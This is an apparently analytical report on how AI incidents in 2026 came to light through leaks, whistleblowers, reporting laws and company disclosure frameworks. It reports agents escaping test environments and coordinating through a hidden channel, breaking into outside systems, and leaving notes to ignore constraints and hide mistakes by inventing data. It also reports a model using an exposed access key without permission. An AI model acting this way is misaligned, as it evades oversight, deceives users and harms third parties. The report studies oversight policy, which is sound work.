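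Later that month, insiders revealed a disagreement at OpenAI. On 10 February an 18-year-old had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Fox News' *OpenAI didn't contact police despite employees flagging mass shooter's concerning chatbot interactions* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that around a dozen employees had known for months about the killer's violent conversations with ChatGPT, and that some had wanted to tell the police. OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025 but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a police referral. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Whether this was an AI incident is debatable, because a person did the harm, but no search of public websites could have uncovered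 the disagreement.

Insiders also supplied some of the most important facts about OpenAI's agents, such as how long officials had known about the German wiki. At the end of September the New York Times described emails in which two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no safeguards.

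Before the emails came to light, OpenAI had admitted that staff failed to grasp the significance of some early warnings in that breach. If the employees' account is right, executives also understood a hazard and accepted it to save time. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Outsiders have not seen the whole email exchange.

In November Reuters reported that employees had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Its five sources, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, said some colleagues concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

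In three of these cases, employees had raised the problem internally before anyone told a journalist, which suggests that people leak after internal warnings fail. The cases are weak evidence of how often such warnings fail, because journalists rarely hear about the ones that worked.

Public resignations have attracted more attention than leaks but revealed less. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, left in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the pressure this put on Congress. Neither statement disclosed a previously unknown incident. Coxon was partly reacting to METR's public report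 on the Hugging Face breach.

### The three firings at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. On 1 September a news site, The Information, claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help read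 the Hugging Face logs. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns. Its full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, mentions a further breach of trust but doesn't describe it. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Korbak said the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says she was told she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive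 message by mistake and reported it immediately.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open criticism, which counts in its favour. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and said he was glad he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the three of mishandling, so their former colleagues can't work out which conduct to avoid.

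The firings could therefore discourage other employees from speaking up, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, and such fear would weaken outside investigations that depend on interviews. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni worries that OpenAI will use the affair to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI told reporters that it still intends to embed outside assessors, and it later announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research.

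### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds an incident in the logs may not qualify. Employers may not punish protected employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues point out that "catastrophic" here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and show the reports to directors each quarter.

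The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader, covering anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through work, including contractors and former employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An employer that punishes someone for any reason after they report a breach has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous tips. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but European employment law probably wouldn't protect them if their employer retaliated.

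The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that by 26 November no committee had taken up the House version for amendment. The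 act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

| Route | Protection | What the employee risks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | SB 53 for safety staff; the EU directive for breaches of EU law | Managers ignore the warning or guess who sent it |
| Board | Much the same as for an internal channel | Directors side with management |
| Regulator | SB 53 and the EU directive; US federal law only for particular kinds of wrongdoing | Dismissal and a long legal fight |
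| Journalist | None under SB 53; the EU directive if authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger | Dismissal and a lawsuit for breach of confidence |
| Public resignation | The same as for a journalist if it reveals confidential facts | Loss of salary and unvested equity, and possibly a lawsuit |

The board has been a weak channel for bringing incidents to light at OpenAI. Directors knew about the 2023 intrusion, but it stayed secret. In early 2024, investigators examined the conduct of Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board had briefly removed. Employees had no confidential way to give them information, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer.

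Employees have approached regulators about contracts and company structure. In April 2025, for example, ten former OpenAI employees asked two state attorneys general to block the company's conversion to a for-profit (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*). Regulators usually keep tips confidential, so employees may also have told them about AI incidents without the public hearing about it.

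### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report particular kinds of illegal conduct, but developing an AI system can be dangerous without being illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresees that a model might break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did, and tells a government body. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee.

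If the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives to warn them about monitoring had taken those emails to a federal agency, they would have needed to identify a law that poor monitoring of a test violated. In California they could have argued that the risk was catastrophic, but the Hugging Face breach came nowhere near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so someone warning of a breach that small would have had a weak claim.

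Grassley's act would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone had broken a law. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues say the courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Still, someone who reports a near miss may find it hard to show that the danger was substantial when nobody got hurt.

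Legislators can also narrow the gap by regulating more of what developers do. If a company has a legal duty to monitor its tests, an employee who reports poor monitoring is reporting a violation, and ordinary whistleblower laws are more likely to apply. This works only for dangers that legislators have thought of, so there is good reason to have the broader standard too.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

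*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

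The study also looked at whether financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These suits are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the frauds in other industries. The gap is consistent with rewards encouraging people to report, but companies in the two groups differ in other ways, and billing fraud may be easier for ordinary staff to notice.

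The SEC's award programme, which Congress created in 2010, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies that already faced something similar under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. This comparison is better than one between industries, although researchers can measure only detected fraud.

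Rewards would be harder to design for AI incidents, because an award is normally a share of a fine or settlement and many AI incidents lead to neither. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and even 30% of that maximum would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. A fixed award, or a fund that replaces lost salary and equity, would suit AI better. The main American proposal, Grassley's act, protects employees from retaliation but doesn't pay them.

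### False alarms, trade secrets and security

Employees can be wrong. Someone who reads one alarming transcript may not know how the test was set up, and the prospect of a reward could encourage weak claims. More than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the SEC received in its 2024 financial year came from two people, though a regulator can filter out such senders fairly easily. Larger rewards do not seem to have lowered the quality of claims under the False Claims Act. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and that a larger share of them ended in settlements. This may not hold for AI, because a regulator would have less experience judging AI incidents than courts have judging fraud.

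False alarms do more damage in the press, where a story may be published before anyone has investigated it. In the AWS and German wiki cases, the companies confirmed that the events had happened. That is encouraging, but both were stories that reporters thought solid enough to print.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. An employee can usually report what an agent did, and to whom, without explaining how the model works. Since 2016, US law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection, too, does not cover reports of dangers that are legal. Astra is a harder case, because the design that OpenAI wanted to keep from competitors was also what worried its safety researchers. Telling a regulator in confidence would have addressed the researchers' concern and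 OpenAI's need for secrecy better than a news article did.

The worry about security is more serious. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. A company facing this kind of threat has good reason to investigate leaks, and its security staff will be suspicious of an employee who exchanges disappearing messages with an outsider.

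But several of the insiders in this section complained that security was too weak, and punishing them would make the company less secure. OpenAI could also make leaks easier to investigate by telling staff exactly what they may share and with whom, as Korbak wants for dealings with auditors. When Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to its systems in October, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including the design of its models.

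## Legal duties and voluntary commitments to report

An employee who takes an incident to a regulator is in a stronger position if the developer had a legal duty to report it. By December 2026, the European Union and California had imposed such duties on developers of the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports under all three go to an authority, and the public may never see them. The harm thresholds in the California and New York laws are also so high that most of the incidents that became known in 2026 probably fall below them.

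### What the laws require

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 73 matters less here because the incidents of 2026 mostly involved general-purpose models in tests and training.

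Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55, and the code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

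California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". FindLaw reproduces the definition from the act's whistleblower chapter, which closely resembles the one that governs reporting. It has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or damage to property.
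- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

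| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing automatically | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
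| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | Authority in the country where the incident happened | Nothing automatically | Set by each member state |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | A yearly anonymised summary | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
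| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing automatically | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's law takes much of its final text from California's, so what triggers a report is probably similar. The main difference for reporting is how quickly incidents must be reported, as METR notes in a comparison of the two laws. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions it as one of three state laws that a federal bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting would displace.

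Under the reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for a developer that never searches its transcripts. Members of the public can also send reports, which helps a little because the owner of an affected website could file one. But the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but citizens and journalists can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

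Every frontier developer must report, but the fine in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to "large" ones, so a smaller company could stay silent without risking this fine. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue. Section 22757.15 also lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If the developer promises there to report near misses, California can enforce that promise. This makes such promises more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them out of the framework.

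The EU code goes furthest in requiring developers to look for incidents as well as report them. Signatories must follow press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. A signatory that did this properly might have learned of the German wiki incident from the wiki's moderators, who were deleting agents' pages in June. These measures would be less useful for finding incidents that leave traces only in the developer's own transcripts.

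### Three incidents tested against the triggers

The table shows how each duty would probably apply to the Hugging Face breach, the four Anthropic intrusions from misconfigured evaluations, and the 20 visa applications. The entries are interpretations of the legal wording, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Duty | Hugging Face breach | Misconfigured evaluations | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
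| EU AI Act and code | Uncertain | Uncertain, but a weaker case | Probably not |
| SB 53 | Uncertain; depends on the deception clause | Probably not | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably as in California | Probably not | Probably not |
| Data-breach laws | Possibly, for Hugging Face | Possibly, for the victims | No sign of a breach |
| Voluntary US practices | Yes | Probably | Probably |

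The Hugging Face breach doesn't meet the first three parts of California's definition. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The breach could qualify only under the remaining clause, which covers deception, because the agents escaped from their test environment and coordinated through a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems. The exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to make agents deceive the company.

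The breach might still not qualify, because slipping past a control is not necessarily a "deceptive technique against" the developer, and the behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own description would help a regulator argue the second point. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company calling the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "work around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions". There is therefore a fair case that the breach was reportable. If it was, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it matched its records with Hugging Face's. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because such reports are confidential.

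Whether EU law required a report depends partly on which model did what. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This seems to exclude the research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. It's also unclear whether the breach caused "serious" harm to property. The code points towards reporting, since it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks among its examples.

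The misconfigured evaluations more clearly fall outside California's definition. Claude broke into real companies, but nobody was injured. The fourth part of the definition requires deception of the developer, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, so that part doesn't apply either. In Europe, the case for reporting rests on the malicious software that 15 outside systems installed and the personal information that one model viewed. Both are real intrusions, but it is hard to call either "serious harm".

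The visa applications probably fall under none of the AI-specific reporting duties. The State Department processed none of them, its systems were intact, and the model concealed nothing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026, and an Anadolu report carried by UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* places 19 of them in August. These accounts outweigh PJ Media's, which placed the 19 in 2025. Most of the applications therefore reached the government after Anthropic had begun looking for this kind of problem, and Anthropic still had no clear legal duty to tell anyone. Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident as federal agencies now define it, but that definition comes from voluntary guidance.

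### Thresholds of harm and exclusions for tests

Most of the known incidents happened during tests or training, and none is known to have injured anyone. A law that requires reports only after a death or injury therefore doesn't require companies to report such warning signs in time to prevent a disaster. According to Merken and Scarcella, a company in the United States that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers the rules of a particular industry.

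Some threshold for reporting makes sense. OpenAI says it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and companies and researchers have been sorting through tens of thousands of possible security incidents. An emergency office with few AI specialists could not investigate all of these within days. A very broad duty could also give developers more reason not to look for incidents.

The exclusion for tests also avoids discouraging research. Researchers deliberately build situations in which a model may lie or resist control, and they might run fewer of these tests if every instance of that behaviour counted as a critical incident. California's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question, which avoids most of the damage a broader exclusion could do. The EU's exclusion for work before release is broader and worse suited to AI agents, which can reach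 other people's computers long before they are released.

Legislators could keep the short deadlines for serious harm and ask for a periodic summary of everything milder. California already has a reporting channel that might work for this. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's reporting page, calls for large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Adding a count of control incidents and near misses, with a short description of each type, would take little work for a developer that already keeps such records. The regulator would then know about the 80 cases without having to treat each one as an emergency.

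Lower thresholds need clear wording, though, which has been hard to achieve elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" could cause similar trouble, since a developer and a regulator could read the same transcript and disagree in good faith.

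### Data breaches and China's rules

All 50 US states require organisations to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and sometimes to notify a regulator as well. Federal laws add duties in healthcare and finance, according to Merken and Scarcella. In the EU, an organisation that controls personal data normally has 72 hours to tell a data protection authority about a breach. These laws apply whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, so applying them doesn't require settling the arguments about testing and loss of control.

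Breach laws are weak here because they mostly place the duty to report on the organisation that held the data. After an AI agent breaks in, the victim may have to write to its customers, while the agent's developer has no matching duty. At least two of the first three organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing, so they could not report the breaches until Anthropic told them. The duty also depends on the type of data. Losing several hundred rows from a live database could require hundreds of letters if the rows contain identity numbers, but product codes would not require any.

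China also relies partly on general cybersecurity rules. Convergence Analysis (2024) describes a December 2023 draft that would have given organisations one hour to report serious incidents. An incident would have qualified if, for example, it caused a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $694,000), compared with California's $1 billion. China adopted a final version in 2025. Separate measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, but that duty concerns what a model writes and would not obviously cover an agent that broke into a server.

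The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it may have missed arrangements that governments keep confidential, but a channel that outsiders can't find is of little use to a victim or a foreign developer.

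### The federal position in the United States

There is no general federal duty to report AI incidents. On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its second batch of cases, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, quotes the task force as calling notification a critical national security duty and "not optional". The task force warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports, but it did not specify penalties or explain how anyone would check compliance.

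A statement like this doesn't create a legal duty, which would require a statute or a regulation authorized by one. It also lacks the details a company would need to follow it. "Immediately" could mean on discovery or after a first investigation, and the reported wording doesn't distinguish a break-in from a stray form.

The government can apply pressure without a new law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the task force's vice chair, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies that want government contracts have a further reason to comply. Such pressure could well produce reports of incidents the government is likely to hear about anyway. It should be less effective for an incident that only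 the developer knows about, because officials can't punish a company for failing to report something they don't know happened.

In mid-October, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Michael to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. According to MeriTalk, the task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to send the president its recommendations, which gives it until 1 February 2027.

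Michael's public remarks suggest he sees the process partly as an alternative to legislation. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November he promised a list, within a week or two, of all the federal laws that already apply to AI developers. He said that without a framework the public trusts, "535 legislators" might write a law that could kill the industry. A list would help companies and victims find existing duties, but it wouldn't close the gap for behaviour discovered in tests.

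By early December, the companies' new promises to the White House were more about oversight than incident reports. They had agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A committee that will judge whether they are keeping their September accord with the president is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The accord is voluntary, but auditors who read a developer's records could find incidents that the developer missed or withheld.

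The most detailed federal document is the set of October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. Besides giving advice on public disclosure, the agencies ask developers to meet any existing legal duties, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They also ask developers to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and NSA, according to The Vanguard USA.

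This covers far more than the state laws do, because a control incident need not harm anyone. All three tested events would probably qualify. The guidance also covers the records that a good report depends on. Hoefer notes that it asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and investigate the root cause before restarting their systems.

But a developer can ignore the practices without breaking any law, and even one that wants to help has a reason to be careful. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A lawyer reviewing a voluntary report would probably cut those details first. A safe harbour that kept the report itself out of court could reduce this problem while still letting victims sue over the incident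 using other evidence.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace these voluntary arrangements with a federal duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, has the clearest timetable. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious ones. The bill's reach would depend on the department, which would decide which models the law covers and set the thresholds after consulting developers.

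Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is broader. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require developers to report AI and cybersecurity incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

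The bill's most disputed part is its override of state law. A single federal duty would spare developers from reporting the same incident to several states, each with its own deadline and definitions. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* accepts that the override has become narrower but objects that no clause ties it to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the override could survive, leaving neither federal nor state rules in force. The post argues that one more sentence in the bill would fix this, and it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

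California's law already has a milder way to avoid duplicate reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow those standards instead. A developer that does so but fails to meet them violates California law. The October practices are unlikely to qualify, because they leave reporting to the developer's discretion.

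Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators to register with the department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Evaluators would have this duty whether or not their client gave permission. The duty would probably not have covered Irregular's faulty test environments, because the risks listed in the draft are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping control, and the 72-hour rule applies only when such a risk is imminent.

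The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Anthropic has an interest in how strict its regulator is, so Congress should look closely at how a "major" incident is defined. If legislators adopt the draft's threshold for blocking a model, 50 casualties or $1 billion, Anthropic's four intrusions would not have to be reported under the duty it proposed.

The main provisions of Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would allow the homeland security secretary to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. That power is only useful if the secretary hears about the incident quickly, so the bill would work better alongside a reporting duty.

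Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework comes closest to covering the incidents of 2026, because it lists loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards as reportable events. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors to the military. Contract terms could come sooner than a general law, but they would bind only companies that want the contracts.

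None of these bills is likely to become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, when their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress while a Republican president remains in office. Crowell & Moring expects support from both parties for rules on advanced models but considers their timing and scope uncertain.

### Companies' own rules

OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September 2026, 12 days after Reuters revealed the wiki incident. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish examples that help others understand how misalignment arises and where safeguards work or fail. The company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour,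 and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

Six reports came out with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries to help it continue long tasks, and included instructions to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users, including by inventing missing data. A third model used someone's exposed access key without permission while looking up earnings figures for a California county, then made up the figures when it couldn't find them. The other three reports involved an agent that put a file on the internet so that it could cite the file, and agents that passed messages or files to one another through channels they weren't supposed to use.

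Apart from the exposed key, these are mostly near misses or harmless incidents that no law would have forced OpenAI to publish. Other developers can use them to check their own models for the same behaviour. The framework does better than the state laws at getting such incidents published.

However, the criteria select incidents for what researchers can learn from them. Researchers might learn nothing from a tenth intrusion by a familiar method, but it could still matter a great deal to the victim. The first batch of six reports did not include the Medicare portal breach, although OpenAI had notified Australia about it six days earlier. The company may have wanted to give the Australian government time to respond, which would be reasonable, but a complete policy would still need a second criterion based on harm to others.

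Anthropic's promise to publish further cases would mean more if it included dates and a severity threshold, because outsiders could then tell whether a month without reports meant there was nothing to report or a review was unfinished. But Anthropic has publicly corrected its earlier accounts, which makes the promise more believable than it would be from a company with no such record.

Developers also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and aims at prevention, whereas an incident report formally notifies a government body of a particular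 event.

Private sharing between developers can be faster than legally required or public reporting, because a developer may warn its peers about a faulty test environment before it has found the cause or cleared a statement with its lawyers. Such a warning in early 2026 might have prevented some of the later intrusions. But private sharing could also leave the public worse informed if companies come to see it as enough. An incident shared only among competitors is still undisclosed, and its victim may not have been told.

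### Have the duties produced any reports?

No authority appears to have published a count of AI incident reports. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register, California Agency Reports, lists no earlier one under *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state's reporting page gives no figures either. The summary will contain only anonymised and combined information, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to be vague to avoid identifying them.

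OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the German wiki is the clearest sign that a duty to report has produced a report. OpenAI seems to have reported an event that had caused no serious harm, perhaps because it read the rules broadly or wanted to be cautious. The public still learned of the wiki from journalists.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach rests on claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The article describes no separate claim for failing to report a critical safety incident under SB 53, the state's main law on AI incidents. OpenAI may have filed a report on time, in which case the reporting duty would have worked, but out of public view. Or the state may have concluded that the breach didn't meet the law's definition of a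 critical safety incident, which would mean that the law didn't cover the best-known AI incident of the year.

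## Investigations, courts and securities filings

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal more than a confidential incident report would, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. Official inquiries and securities filings can also uncover facts that a developer hasn't volunteered.

| Tool | Legal power behind it | If the company refuses or misleads | What the public sees |
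|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission request for information | Article 91 of the EU AI Act | Fines | Usually nothing before enforcement |
| US Federal Trade Commission demand | Consumer protection law | A court order to comply | Usually nothing unless the agency sues or settles |
| Letter from a US senator | None, unless a committee follows it with a subpoena | Political pressure, or contempt proceedings after a subpoena | Whatever either side publishes |
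| Parliamentary hearing | Parliament's power to summon witnesses | Contempt of parliament, which is hard to enforce abroad | Most testimony |
| Securities filing | Securities law | Lawsuits by investors and official penalties | The whole filing |
| Civil discovery | Court rules | Court sanctions | Evidence filed or shown openly in court |

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, is the fullest example of authorities discovering what an AI developer had not disclosed. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

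Cruise described the crash to several regulators the next day and played them a video. It also had to file crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its early reports covered the first impact but left out the dragging.

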